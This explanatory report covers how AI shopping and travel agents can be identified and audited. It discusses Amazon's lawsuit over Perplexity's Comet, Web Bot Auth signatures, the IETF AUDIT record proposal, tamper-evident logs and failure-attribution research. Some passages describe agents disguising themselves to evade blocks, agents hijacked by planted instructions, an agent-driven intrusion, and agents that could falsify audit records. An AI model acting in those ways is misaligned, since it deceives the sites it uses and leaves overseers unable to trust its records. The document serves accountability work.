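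Amazon communicates only with Ana's browser. Amazon's logs contain her account, her home's IP address and the browser's user-agent string, all of which can look the same as when she shops by herself. A published list of Perplexity's IP addresses would not help Amazon detect the agent, because Perplexity's servers never connect to Amazon. According to a Perplexity blog post quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), users' login details also stay on their own devices.

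### A name that any program can send

The user-agent string was the centre of the dispute. Chrome on a Windows computer sends something like this with every request:

```
User-Agent: Mozilla/5.0 (Windows NT 10.0; Win64; x64)
  AppleWebKit/537.36 (KHTML, like Gecko)
  Chrome/142.0.0.0 Safari/537.36
```

Websites use the user-agent string to decide which version of a page a browser can display. Browser makers long ago began including each other's names in it so that sites would not send their browsers inferior pages, which is why Chrome's string also mentions Mozilla and Safari. A programmer can make any program send Chrome's exact string with one line of code.

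Comet could disclose its assistant by adding text such as `ExampleAgent/1.0` to the string whenever the assistant is active. Ana may look at some hats herself and then hand over to the assistant in the same session. If the string contained the same "Comet" label throughout, Amazon could tell which browser she used but not whether she or the assistant chose the hat.

In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Chrome and demanded that the agent identify itself, as Amazon's conditions of use require. According to the letter, Amazon blocked Comet's agent in August 2025, and Perplexity released a new version that got around the block within 24 hours.

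A user-agent string that resembles Chrome's is weak evidence that Perplexity meant to deceive. Comet uses Chromium, the open-source software behind Chrome and Microsoft Edge, and a Chromium browser sends a Chrome-like string unless its maker changes it. Changing the string to get around a block would be much stronger evidence, but the companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly did that.

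Amazon's complaint also alleges that flaws in Comet endanger users and that Comet deprives them of Amazon's personalised shopping pages. Educated Guesswork, a blog on internet security, separates these two allegations from the Chrome allegation. An accurate user-agent string would fix neither problem, but it would let Amazon decide what to do about them.

### The lawsuit and the injunction

Amazon sued in a federal court in California on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The CFAA punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. It is primarily a criminal statute, but a victim who loses at least $5,000 in a year can also sue.

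Amazon's best precedent was a 2016 decision about Power Ventures, a company that let people see their contacts from several social networks on one page. As Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains, the court held that Facebook could revoke the company's access even though users had willingly shared their logins. Power Ventures broke the law by continuing to access the site after Facebook told it to stop.

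On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She had indicated that the decision was a close call. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. She also accepted that Amazon had lost more than $5,000, partly through the time its employees spent building tools to detect and block Comet. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

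### Why the court treated the user as the actor

On 4 August a three-judge panel cancelled the injunction. Smith's opinion for the panel, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), concerns one word in the statute, "accesses".

The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and Smith reads this as a person or an organisation. The assistant is neither, however advanced, so it cannot be the one that accesses Amazon. The panel also concluded that Perplexity does not use the assistant as a tool to enter Amazon's computers. The user enters them with the assistant's help, and Perplexity does not enter them merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

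Smith distinguished the two closest precedents. In Power Ventures, the court had assumed that the company accessed Facebook and discussed only whether it had permission. In a 2022 case, the judge found no access by the company BrandTotal, whose browser extension had collected data that Facebook had already sent to users. But Comet's assistant does more than collect data passively.

The panel also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguities in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity were committing a crime by shopping in Ana's account, prosecutors might accuse Ana of helping. Smith doubted that Congress meant to expose people to prosecution for using a browser's assistant.

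A preliminary injunction also requires evidence of likely harm, and the panel found Amazon's evidence weak. Amazon argued that the assistant might not pick the best price or delivery option, which Smith considered too abstract. According to Perplexity, Amazon's security expert could not fully reproduce the risks he described. Only one of his examples involved a shopping site, and it was not Amazon.

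### What the court left open

The panel did not decide whether an agent must identify itself. It also did not decide whether Amazon had authorised the access, whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, or whether the answer would change if Perplexity had more control over the assistant. In a footnote, the panel added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

The law firm Cooley concludes in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* that courts might treat an agent differently if it had more autonomy or if its maker's servers contacted the website directly. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, advises companies in *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the sites their agents use.

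That advice may make agents harder to trace. The website's operator can see that a connection comes from a company's data centre, but when the agent runs in the customer's browser, the connection appears to come from an ordinary household. AI companies now have a legal reason to prefer running agents in the browser, which leaves the website with less evidence.

*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) welcomed the ruling as narrow and better reasoned than the injunction. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published the article, is less sure that the ruling settles much. He points to a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster successfully sued a company whose software helped brokers buy up tickets. As he understands the facts, the brokers ran the software, but the company relayed their requests through many IP addresses so that Ticketmaster would block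 fewer of them. He expects courts to examine what each provider does for its users, and thinks a provider that does enough could become the legal actor, though it is not yet known how much is enough.

The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, supported Amazon's request for a rehearing. According to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026), the group argued that the panel had ignored facts showing Perplexity's control of the assistant and had created "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court denied the request on 10 September.

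### The amended lawsuit and the block on Muse

Amazon then filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract law (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon also alleges in the complaint that Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. This could matter a great deal if Amazon can prove it, because the panel limited its ruling to the facts before it.

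At a hearing in November, the judge indicated that a claim about the actions of Perplexity's own employees might be viable, according to *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026). By 1 December she had dismissed part of the amended suit but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Treating devices separately makes sense after the August ruling, because who "accesses" Amazon may depend on how each version of the software communicates.

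Amazon had meanwhile begun to block Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions they had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. When it launched Muse, Meta had said that the assistant could use passwords from secure storage without seeing them.

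Amazon evidently recognised Muse anyway. Websites can often detect software by how it moves around a page or how fast it sends requests, but this takes work and produces mistakes. A site may block a customer who types quickly and miss an agent that has learned to pause.

### A legal actor without a reliable record

Under the August ruling, Amazon would be correct to log Ana as the person who accessed the site when Comet bought her hat, but it could not tell from that log whether she or the assistant chose the hat. If the assistant ordered a child's size by mistake, Amazon would see an ordinary order from Ana's account, and she would have trouble proving that she had not clicked the wrong button.

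Perplexity may have better evidence, because its servers received the screenshots and sent the instructions. But Ana could get these records only if Perplexity had kept them and was willing to share them. The user may therefore have less evidence of what happened than the company, even though the user is the one who counts as the actor.

According to Kaba's letter, Perplexity's earlier "Buy with Pro" feature placed customers' orders in 2024 through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon needs to know both who the customer was and that Perplexity was involved to reconstruct a purchase. Its account records for Buy with Pro orders would have shown Perplexity's involvement without making clear who the customer was. Comet creates the opposite problem, because the records show only the customer.

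More complete records reduce users' privacy. On 27 November two Comet users filed a proposed class action, described in CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*. They allege that Comet sends Perplexity the address of every page they visit, even after they switch off data collection. One of them says he used the browser for banking and medical research. If the allegation is true, Perplexity's records could help reconstruct a disputed purchase, but they also contain much that users would prefer to keep private.

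Because the user is the legal actor, Amazon may hold the user to its terms. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue customers instead of Perplexity. Amazon seems unlikely to want to sue many of its customers, but it could close their accounts.

### Signing requests with Web Bot Auth

Web Bot Auth is a proposed method for automated visitors to sign their web requests. Engineers at Google and at Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, drafted it. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a general standard for signing web messages.

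The operator publishes its public key in a key directory, a file at a fixed location on its own website. Suppose Ana's travel company does this at `travel.example`, and its agent then searches an airline's site for flights to San José (SJO). In simplified form, the request could look like this:

```
GET /flights?to=SJO HTTP/1.1
Host: airline.example
User-Agent: TravelAgent/4.0
Signature-Agent: "travel.example"
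Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent");
  created=1796133600;expires=1796133660;
  keyid="k7Qx...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:mB4t...:
```

The `Signature-Agent` line identifies whose key directory to consult. `Signature-Input` lists what the agent signed: `@authority`, which is the name of the site the request is meant for, and the `Signature-Agent` line itself. The signature also covers the remaining details in `Signature-Input`. The two long numbers are the times, one minute apart, when the signature becomes valid and when it expires. The `keyid` identifies the key, and the `tag` shows that the signature is for Web Bot Auth.

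The airline checks the request as follows:

1. It fetches the key directory from the travel company's site, or uses a recent copy, and finds the key that matches the `keyid`.
2. It rebuilds the text that the agent should have signed, using its own name and the details in the request.
3. It uses the public key to check that the signature matches this text.
4. It checks that the signature has not expired.
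5. It decides whether to let the travel company's agents in.

If a thief copied these lines into a request to a hotel's website, the check would fail because the hotel has a different name. The thief could still resend them to the airline until the minute was up, unless the agent had also signed a single-use number. The drafts recommend that signatures last no longer than a day, but a much shorter limit is safer.

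The signature in this example does not cover the first line of the request, so somebody could change SJO to SJC, the California airport, and the signature would still match. Encryption makes such a change difficult in transit, but the airline could not later use the stored signature to prove which city the agent had asked for. An operator that wanted better evidence could sign the full address and a hash of anything the agent typed into a form.

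| Question | What a valid signature shows |
|---|---|
| Which software acted? | Little, unless the operator uses a separate key for each product |
| Which running copy? | Usually nothing, because many copies share a key |
| Who ran it? | The website whose key signed the request, and so the operator if that website is known to be the operator's |
| On whose authority? | Nothing |

Web Bot Auth therefore mainly shows who ran the agent. A fraudster can register a new website, publish a key there and send valid signatures, so the airline still has to decide whom it trusts. The airline would also need a delegated credential to learn whether Ana authorised the search.

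Signing Comet's requests would be awkward because the browser runs on users' computers. If Perplexity put the same private key in every copy, someone would soon extract it. Perplexity's servers could instead produce the signatures and send them with the instructions to click. Amazon's log would then record both Ana's account and Perplexity, but this would not imply that Perplexity had accessed the site in the legal sense.

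The underlying signature standard, RFC 9421, dates from 2024. The parts specific to bots began as Internet-Drafts, and the IETF set up a working group for them in 2025. The *AI Agent Index* is still the best independent evidence on adoption, and ChatGPT Agent was the only product in it that signed its requests. The index counts products, so it does not show what share of agents' requests carry signatures. Amazon's cloud business announced support for Web Bot Auth in late 2025, but the announcement does not show how many customers use it.

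### Why agents stay silent

A company that identifies its agent makes the agent easier to block. In August 2025, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*, Amazon added AI systems from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to its robots.txt, a public file that lists the automated visitors a website does not want and the pages they should avoid. The file affects only programs built to check it for their own names and comply, so companies that follow it lose access before those that ignore it.

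Kaba demanded in the letter that Perplexity identify its agent and respect whatever Amazon decided about it. Amazon had already told Perplexity that the agent was unwelcome, so if Perplexity had identified it, Amazon would have excluded it. Some products in the *AI Agent Index* imitate a person's browser, probably in part because their developers also fear being blocked.

One of Amazon's arguments for disclosure is security. Comet had known weaknesses, and Kaba cites reports that attackers could make it steal data or fall for phishing emails. The Ninth Circuit found this evidence insufficient for an injunction, but the general argument is reasonable. If researchers discovered a serious flaw in one agent, a website that knew which orders came from it could hold them until the customers confirmed. A hijacked agent would often still identify itself, because planted instructions change what it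 does without changing how its maker signs its requests.

Disclosure would do less against ordinary fraud, because a thief with stolen cards can write a program that sends Chrome's user-agent string and no signature. Signatures would help a website sort its traffic only if most honest agents used them, since the website could then examine unsigned traffic more closely.

Advertising gives Amazon another reason to want agents to identify themselves, because advertisers gain little when only software views their advertisements. PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* reports that Amazon earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, and that it said it had to build new systems to filter out Comet's traffic. Labelled traffic would be easier to filter. But Amazon also has a conflict of interest, because agents that skip sponsored listings threaten its advertising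 revenue, and it develops competing shopping tools, including one that buys from other companies' websites.

Perplexity presents the dispute as being about customers' freedom to choose their tools. In a post quoted by Customer Experience Dive, it accused Amazon of denying people the right to have an assistant act for them. Amazon's spokesperson compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which have to deal openly with restaurants. Each side's description assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether Comet's assistant is the customer's helper or a separate business between the customer and the shop.

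Civil-liberties groups supported Perplexity in court for reasons that go beyond shopping. The Knight First Amendment Institute called the August ruling a win for user control and for journalists and researchers who study online platforms. These researchers often use automated tools to see what a platform shows to different people. A platform that could recognise these tools could block them or show them something else. The institute's argument concerns anti-hacking law, however, so someone could accept it and still want agents to identify themselves when they buy things.

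A law could require agents to identify themselves at certain moments and also limit a website's right to refuse them for that reason alone. Without such a limit, a company that signs its agent's requests may lose access to a large shop while a competitor that does not sign keeps access, so voluntary signing will probably spread mainly on websites that welcome agents. If Amazon wins on contract law instead, each website could set its own rule in its terms of service. Anonymous credentials might ease the problem in some cases by letting an agent show that it meets a site's conditions without naming its maker.

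The case for requiring agents to identify themselves is strongest when they pay or sign contracts, since a mistake then costs somebody money, and much weaker when they only read pages that a person could read. While the assistant compares hats for Ana, Amazon has little need to know that it is software. If the wrong hat arrived, a signature covering the final order would help both Ana and Amazon by showing that software had placed the order, although it would not show whether Ana had approved that hat.

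## The proposal for an audit record that several organisations share

A signed web request gives one website information about one visitor. To find out how Ana ended up with a ticket to California, an investigator would need records from the travel company, the fare company and the airline, and a way to tell that they all concern the same booking. Mirja Kühlewind of the telecoms equipment maker Ericsson and Henk Birkholz of Fraunhofer SIT, a German computer security research institute, have proposed a common method for making and linking such records, called AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability).

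*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives an example much like Ana's. A user asks for a cheap flight, and the request passes through the user's agent, a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent. The user gets a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Without linked records, a user who wants a refund cannot find out which agent was at fault.

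### A refusal and a second attempt

The draft's first version, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, appeared in May 2026. The September version drops "AI" from the title and presents the method as suitable for complex delegated work in general.

On 22 May, Kühlewind (2026) submitted *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, a request to the IETF for a Birds of a Feather session (BoF). Wood, in *Birds of a Feather at IETF 126 Vienna*, describes a BoF as an initial discussion, open to the whole IETF community, of a topic that may be ripe for new work. Kühlewind requested a BoF of the kind that tests whether there is enough agreement, and a narrow enough scope, to set up a working group, and expected about 100 people to attend.

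The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July, 12 days before its Vienna meeting began. The public history of the request does not give a reason. A later attempt succeeded, and AUDIT got a 90-minute session at the San Francisco meeting in November. The agenda ruled out presentations of technical solutions and gave its longest slot, 30 minutes, to an open discussion of what a working group should cover. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) lists the session among several at the meeting that dealt with identifying agents. She thinks perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents is to help determine liability.

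It is not yet clear whether the IETF will form a working group. Two individuals proposed the September draft, which has no formal standing in the IETF and expires on 11 March 2027 unless they renew it. *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (Birkholz, 2026), circulated in May, proposes a working group that would define formats and protocol extensions but not auditing policies. Laws, contracts or customers would still have to make companies keep the records.

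### What a record contains

The draft proposes four types of record.

| Type | What it captures | Example from Ana's booking |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction record | Prompts, answers, approvals and refusals, including conversations between agents | Ana asks for a flight to San José, Costa Rica |
| Delegation record | Who gave authority to whom, and with what limits | The travel agent asks the fare agent to search for flights |
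| Action record | A call to a tool or service, at the point where it took effect | The airline sells a ticket |
| Authorization transition record | A change in what an agent may do | Ana raises her limit from 500 to 550 dollars |

Authorization transition records are useful for agents that run for a long time. Kühlewind and Birkholz mention a procurement agent that orders stock for days or weeks while approvals and policies change. Suppose it places an order on Tuesday, and by Friday its limits have changed to forbid such an order. An auditor can follow the recorded transitions in sequence to work out what the agent was allowed to do on Tuesday.

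Each record has its own identifier, a trace identifier shared by all records of one task, and a parent identifier for the event that led to the recorded one. It also includes the time, the actor, the principal, the delegation chain and the permissions in force.

Each party records its own part of the transaction, so no central observer has to watch all of it. A service such as the airline's should record the request as it arrived, even if the agent later reports sending something different.

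### How the shared context travels

Programmers already use a web standard called W3C Trace Context to follow a request through several programs. It attaches an identifier to the request, and every program that handles it passes the identifier on and can log it. But the standard has no place to record who is acting, on whose behalf and with what permission. Kühlewind and Birkholz want to add one.

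One option is to use HTTP headers, the lines of technical information that accompany a web request. When the travel agent orders Ana's ticket, it might send these:

```
Audit-Trace-ID: trip-77
Audit-Parent-ID: act-1
Audit-Actor: travel-agent
Audit-On-Behalf-Of: ana
Audit-Delegation-Chain: ana, travel-agent
```

The names are provisional. The same information could instead go in the OAuth token that authorises the request, where the issuer's signature protects it from changes.

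The trace identifier stays the same from Ana's first message to the sale of the ticket, while the parent identifier changes at every step. The airline copies both into its own record. An investigator can later collect all the records marked `trip-77` and use the parent identifiers to put them in order.

This works only if every company passes the context on. If the travel agent fills in the airline's ordinary web form, the airline may ignore the extra headers, and a browser assistant like Comet's may not send any. Sweeney, an engineer who commented on the proposal, asked for guidance on chains in which one step uses cookies or API keys instead of OAuth. Much of what agents do on the web today works this way, but the delegation chains in the September draft still rely on OAuth.

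### One booking in three records

If all three companies had used AUDIT when Ana bought her ticket, the travel company's chat software would have stored her request in an interaction record, `int-1`. The records below follow the draft's samples, but with shorter names and a few added details of the trip.

The travel company makes a delegation record when its agent asks the fare agent for a flight to SJO, the airport in Costa Rica:

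```
{
  "event_id": "del-1",
  "trace_id": "trip-77",
  "parent_id": "int-1",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-01T14:01:00Z",
  "type": "delegation",
  "delegator": "travel-agent",
  "delegatee": "fare-agent",
  "scope": ["flights:search"],
  "constraints": { "to": "SJO", "max_usd": 500 }
}
```

The fare company makes an action record when its agent answers:

```
{
  "event_id": "act-1",
  "trace_id": "trip-77",
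  "parent_id": "del-1",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-01T14:02:00Z",
  "type": "action",
  "actor": "fare-agent",
  "on_behalf_of": "ana",
  "action": { "operation": "offer_flight",
              "to": "SJC", "usd": 430 },
  "delegation_chain": ["ana", "travel-agent", "fare-agent"]
}
```

The airline makes another when it sells the ticket:

```
{
  "event_id": "act-2",
  "trace_id": "trip-77",
  "parent_id": "act-1",
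  "timestamp": "2026-12-01T14:03:00Z",
  "type": "action",
  "actor": "travel-agent",
  "on_behalf_of": "ana",
  "action": { "operation": "sell_ticket",
              "to": "SJC", "usd": 430 },
  "delegation_chain": ["ana", "travel-agent"]
}
```

The travel agent asked for the right airport, the fare agent offered a flight to the wrong one (SJC is in California), and the travel agent bought it anyway. The error started at the fare company, and the travel company missed a chance to catch it.

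### When one record is missing

Suppose the fare company has lost its record, or never made one. The investigator still knows that the travel agent asked for SJO and bought a ticket to SJC. The fare agent may have offered the wrong flight, or it may have offered the right one and the travel agent may have picked the wrong San Jose from a menu on the airline's site. Each company can blame the other, and the two remaining records are consistent with both accounts.

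The airline's record still refers to `act-1` as its parent, so the investigator can see that a record is missing, but not what was in it.

| Missing item | What the other records cannot settle |
|---|---|
| The travel company's record | Whether its agent asked for the right airport |
| The fare company's record | Which flight its agent offered |
| The airline's record | Whether the travel agent ordered the wrong ticket or the airline issued it by mistake |
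| The trace and parent identifiers | Which records belong to the same booking |

The travel company could protect itself by also recording the answer it received. Matching records would be strong evidence of what the answer was, because each company would rather blame the other. It would make sense for both sides to record any exchange that commits somebody to spending money.

Another gap in the format is that the airline's record has only one parent, although the purchase depended on both Ana's instructions and the fare agent's answer. Provenance records handle this better because they form a network that links each result to all the data, activities and people it came from. The W3C has had a general standard for them, PROV, since 2013. *PROV-AGENT* (2025), by Renan Souza and colleagues, extends it to AI agents, so that prompts and model outputs become part of the network. A provenance record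 of Ana's booking might show which web page the fare agent took the California flight from, so an investigator who suspected planted instructions would know to check that page.

### Who keeps the records

Kühlewind and Birkholz propose sending records to an audit store separate from the agent. An agent's log of its own actions can help engineers fix a fault, but it is poor evidence in a dispute because the agent's operator could have edited it. In the strictest version of the design, an independent service puts the records in a standard form, signs them and registers them.

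The draft also describes a cheaper arrangement, in which each company runs its own store and sends its records to the company it is dealing with over their existing connection. This requires more trust in the companies than an independent store would. But it would have helped in the example above, because the travel company would still have had a copy of `act-1` after the fare company lost the original. If the fare company had also signed the record, it could hardly claim that the travel company had made it up.

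An investigator would also have to find the records. The draft suggests an optional search interface that would let an authorised auditor look up records by principal, agent, tool or time. Without one, the investigator would have to ask each company separately, much as OpenAI and Hugging Face had to compare notes by hand.

### What attestations and receipts add

An attestation adds to a signed record evidence about the software that produced it. The IETF's framework for this is Remote Attestation Procedures, or RATS. A typical check of the fare company's computer would go like this:

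1. As the computer starts, it calculates a hash of each piece of software it loads.
2. A protected chip signs these hashes.
3. A separate service, the verifier, checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of approved versions.
4. The verifier signs its result, and the fare company attaches the result to `act-1`.

The investigator could then tell that `act-1` came from, say, version 4.2 of the fare agent and not from a modified copy. The attestation would not show whether version 4.2 can distinguish the two cities. Weaker forms of attestation are possible. In the weakest, the agent only signs its own claims. If no evidence is available, the record can note its absence, which may interest an auditor.

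A transparency receipt shows that a record existed at a certain time. The draft relies on SCITT, another set of IETF specifications, for these receipts. The fare company signs its record and submits it to a transparency service, which adds it to a log and returns a signed receipt. The service can add entries to the log but cannot change or remove old ones undetected. The fare company can submit just a hash of the content, which keeps Ana's travel plans out of a log that other people may be able to read. But somebody then has to keep the original, because nobody can recover the record from its hash.

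### Hash chains

The simplest log that reveals tampering is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash depends on the one before. If H stands for the hash calculation, the first three hashes are:

```
h1 = H(record 1)
h2 = H(record 2 + h1)
h3 = H(record 3 + h2)
```

If the fare company changes record 1, then h1, h2 and h3 all change. The company can recalculate all three hashes and produce a log that looks consistent. But if the airline saved the old h3, the new one will not match it. A hash chain reveals changes made by the log's own operator only if somebody else keeps a recent hash.

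*AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026), a separate proposal from one software company, applies this to agents. Each record of an agent's actions contains the hash of that agent's previous record, and the chain leads back to a signed document made when the agent was created. If a record refers to a predecessor that nobody can find, auditors must treat the break as evidence of forgery or omission. This rule is strict because a crash or a full disk could also cause a break. Hood does not put these hashes in a transparency log, so an operator who rebuilt the whole chain could be caught only if other parties had kept some of the old hashes.

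Hash chains are also slow to check. To show that the first of a million records belongs to a chain, given only the latest hash, someone has to recalculate the hashes of all 999,999 later records. An airline that sells tickets all day would not do that for every booking.

### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, solves this problem by combining hashes in pairs. With eight records it looks like this:

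```
                  root
             /            \
         h1234            h5678
        /     \          /     \
      h12     h34      h56     h78
      / \     / \      / \     / \
     h1  h2  h3  h4   h5  h6  h7  h8
```

The bottom row contains the hashes of the individual records. The log's operator hashes h1 and h2 together to get h12, combines h12 with h34 to get h1234, and continues until one hash, the root, remains. The operator signs and publishes the root. Changing any record changes the root.

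Suppose `act-1` is record 3. To prove that it is in the log, the transparency service sends Ana's lawyer three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The lawyer's software does the rest:

1. It hashes record 3 to get h3.
2. It combines h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. It combines h12 with h34 to get h1234.
4. It combines h1234 with h5678 to get the root, and compares the result with the signed one.

If they match, record 3 was in the log when the operator signed that root. The lawyer does not need to see the other seven records.

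The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of records adds only one level. Twenty levels are enough for 1,048,576 records, so proving that one record is among a million takes about 20 hashes. A common type of hash is 32 bytes long, which makes the proof 640 bytes. For a billion records, the proof needs about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. A real receipt is slightly larger because it also includes a signature and the record's position.

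The operator can use a similarly short proof to show that today's tree contains all of yesterday's records, unchanged and in the same order. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that secure websites, has used both kinds of proof since 2013.

A dishonest operator could still keep two trees and show one to Ana and the other to the fare company. Outsiders can catch this by comparing the signed roots they received, and some systems appoint witnesses to do so. Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance* (2026) describes a commercial product that records agents' calls to models, tools and other services as they pass through a company's gateway. The product puts hashes of these records in a transparency log, while the records stay in the customer's storage. According to the vendor, separately administered witnesses can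 detect if someone rewrites or shortens the history they have already seen. The vendor also concedes that the gateway does not capture business outcomes, so a full investigation would need records from the company's other applications.

### Incomplete, false and late records

A valid proof shows that a record is in the log and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the log contains every action. If the fare agent had consulted a fourth company and recorded nothing about it, no record would refer to that company, and the log would look complete.

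A record can also be false from the start. The fare company's software could write that it offered a flight to SJO when it had offered one to SJC. The transparency service would still issue a receipt, because it has no way to check what the agent did.

A receipt makes it harder to invent a record after a complaint. Ana noticed her mistake two days after the booking. If the fare company wrote a record on 3 December and dated it 1 December, the receipt would show that it registered the record on 3 December. That two-day gap looks suspicious only if companies normally register records at once. The draft calls for registering important records before they leave the company's systems, or as soon as the network allows.

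Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture fails if a service refuses to record what happened, or if the operators of all the parts conspire. The best check on a false record is a second record kept by another party, as with the forged transcripts in the Hugging Face case. That check is missing when one company runs the agent, the service and the audit store.

### Finding the responsible agent in a complete log

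Even a complete and truthful log may not make it obvious who caused a failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Shaokun Zhang, Ming Yin and colleagues tested how well language models could identify the cause from logs. They collected logs of failed tasks from 127 systems in which several agents worked together. Human annotators marked the agent responsible in each log and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step where a correction would have made the task succeed.

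Models then tried to find both the agent responsible for the error and the decisive step. They read the whole log at once, went through it one step at a time, or repeatedly chose which half contained the error. The best method found the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time. Some methods did worse than random guessing. Reading the whole log at once worked better than going step by step for finding the agent, but worse for finding the decisive step.

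Later methods did considerably better on the same logs. In *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025), the model has to suggest a cause, propose the smallest correction, and predict whether the task would then have succeeded. It found the right step 47.46% of the time for systems assembled by software and 29.31% for systems designed by hand. *AgenTracer* (2025) produced training examples with known causes of failure by replaying failed runs with individual steps corrected and by inserting errors into successful runs. A small model trained on these examples outperformed much larger general models by up to 18%.

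These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, so current models may do even better. But a tool that picks the wrong step more than half the time can only suggest where an investigator should look first. Tracing who wrote something is much easier than working out whose decision caused a failure. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion could trace almost every message in their final sample, but struggled to name one agent that had decided to attack.

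Replaying a run would also be difficult in Ana's case, because three companies would have to run their systems again with the same data.

The definition of the decisive step is also debatable. Under the "earliest step" rule, the fare agent is responsible for Ana's ticket, because a correct offer would have prevented the mistake. But the travel agent could also have prevented it by checking the airport code, and a court might hold the travel company responsible even though its error came later.

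### Overlap with existing standards

When Kühlewind and Birkholz announced the proposal in May, Thomas Fossati, an engineer at Linaro, pointed out that it overlapped with at least four existing IETF groups. In a message that Birkholz quotes, Fossati called the overlap both good and bad, and suggested telling those groups about the proposal early to reduce the risk of conflict. Birkholz forwarded the draft charter to the attestation group the same day.

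The reply in the draft is that AUDIT would connect existing standards instead of replacing them.

| Existing work | What it provides | What AUDIT would add |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth | Tokens that show what an agent may do, and for whom | A link from each permission to the request and the action |
| WIMSE | Identities for running programs | Labels that distinguish an AI agent from a person or an ordinary service |
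| RATS | Evidence about what software was running | Rules for attaching that evidence to a record |
| SCITT | Receipts for entries in a transparency log | Rules for which agent records to submit, and in what form |
| W3C Trace Context | An identifier that follows a request | Identity, delegation and permission |

The only entirely new item in Kühlewind's request is a data model for the records. This is reasonable, because none of the existing standards would have let an investigator match the fare company's record to the airline's and see under what authority each agent acted. But it also means AUDIT depends on work that other groups have not finished. Flanagan reports that the OAuth and WIMSE groups were discussing in November whether an identifier refers to a piece of software or one running instance of it. Until they settle that, two companies could both write `fare-agent` in their records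 and mean different things.

The overlap is most troublesome for delegation chains. Under the proposal, an OAuth token would contain one chain, in its signed `act` entry, and the audit context would contain a second, simpler list that any program can read. A faulty or dishonest agent could leave a name out of the simpler list. If the fare agent appeared in the token but not in the audit list, an investigator would need a rule for which record to trust. Kühlewind and Birkholz list a way to reconcile the two chains as future work.

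## Identifying an agent without identifying its user

AUDIT's trace identifier would let an investigator collect three companies' records of Ana's booking. An employer or advertiser who obtained those records could use the identifier in the same way. An identifier that stayed the same at every website all year would reveal much more about her.

Flanagan points out that people may use agents to manage a medical condition, or to look for a new contract without their current clients knowing. Ordinary web tracking can show that somebody visited several airlines' websites, but an agent's instructions can show that they wanted a flight that suited a medical condition, cost less than a certain amount and got them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The airline may need to know about the medical condition, but not the interview. An AUDIT interaction record could contain the whole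 request.

### Ten services and 45 pairs of records

Linkability is the degree to which someone can recognise that separate records concern the same agent or person. Suppose Ana's agent uses ten services, including a pharmacy, a job site and an airline. There are 45 possible pairs among them. If the agent shows every service the same identifier, any pair can match their records. If it shows each service a different identifier, no pair can do so by identifier alone. If it uses one identifier for five services and another for the other five, 20 pairs can match their records.

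The agent can produce separate identifiers by hashing one secret number together with each website's name:

```
pharmacy:  H(secret + "pharmacy.example") = 8f21...
job site:  H(secret + "jobs.example")     = c07d...
```

The pharmacy sees `8f21...` at every visit, so it can recognise a returning customer. Without the secret, it cannot work out which identifier the job site sees.

Other data can still link the records. If four of the ten services have Ana's email address, the six pairs among those four become linkable again. A card number or delivery address has the same effect, and cookies, the time of a visit or an unusual combination of browser settings can also link records. The task may identify her too, since few people land in a city at 8:10 and have an interview there at 10:00.

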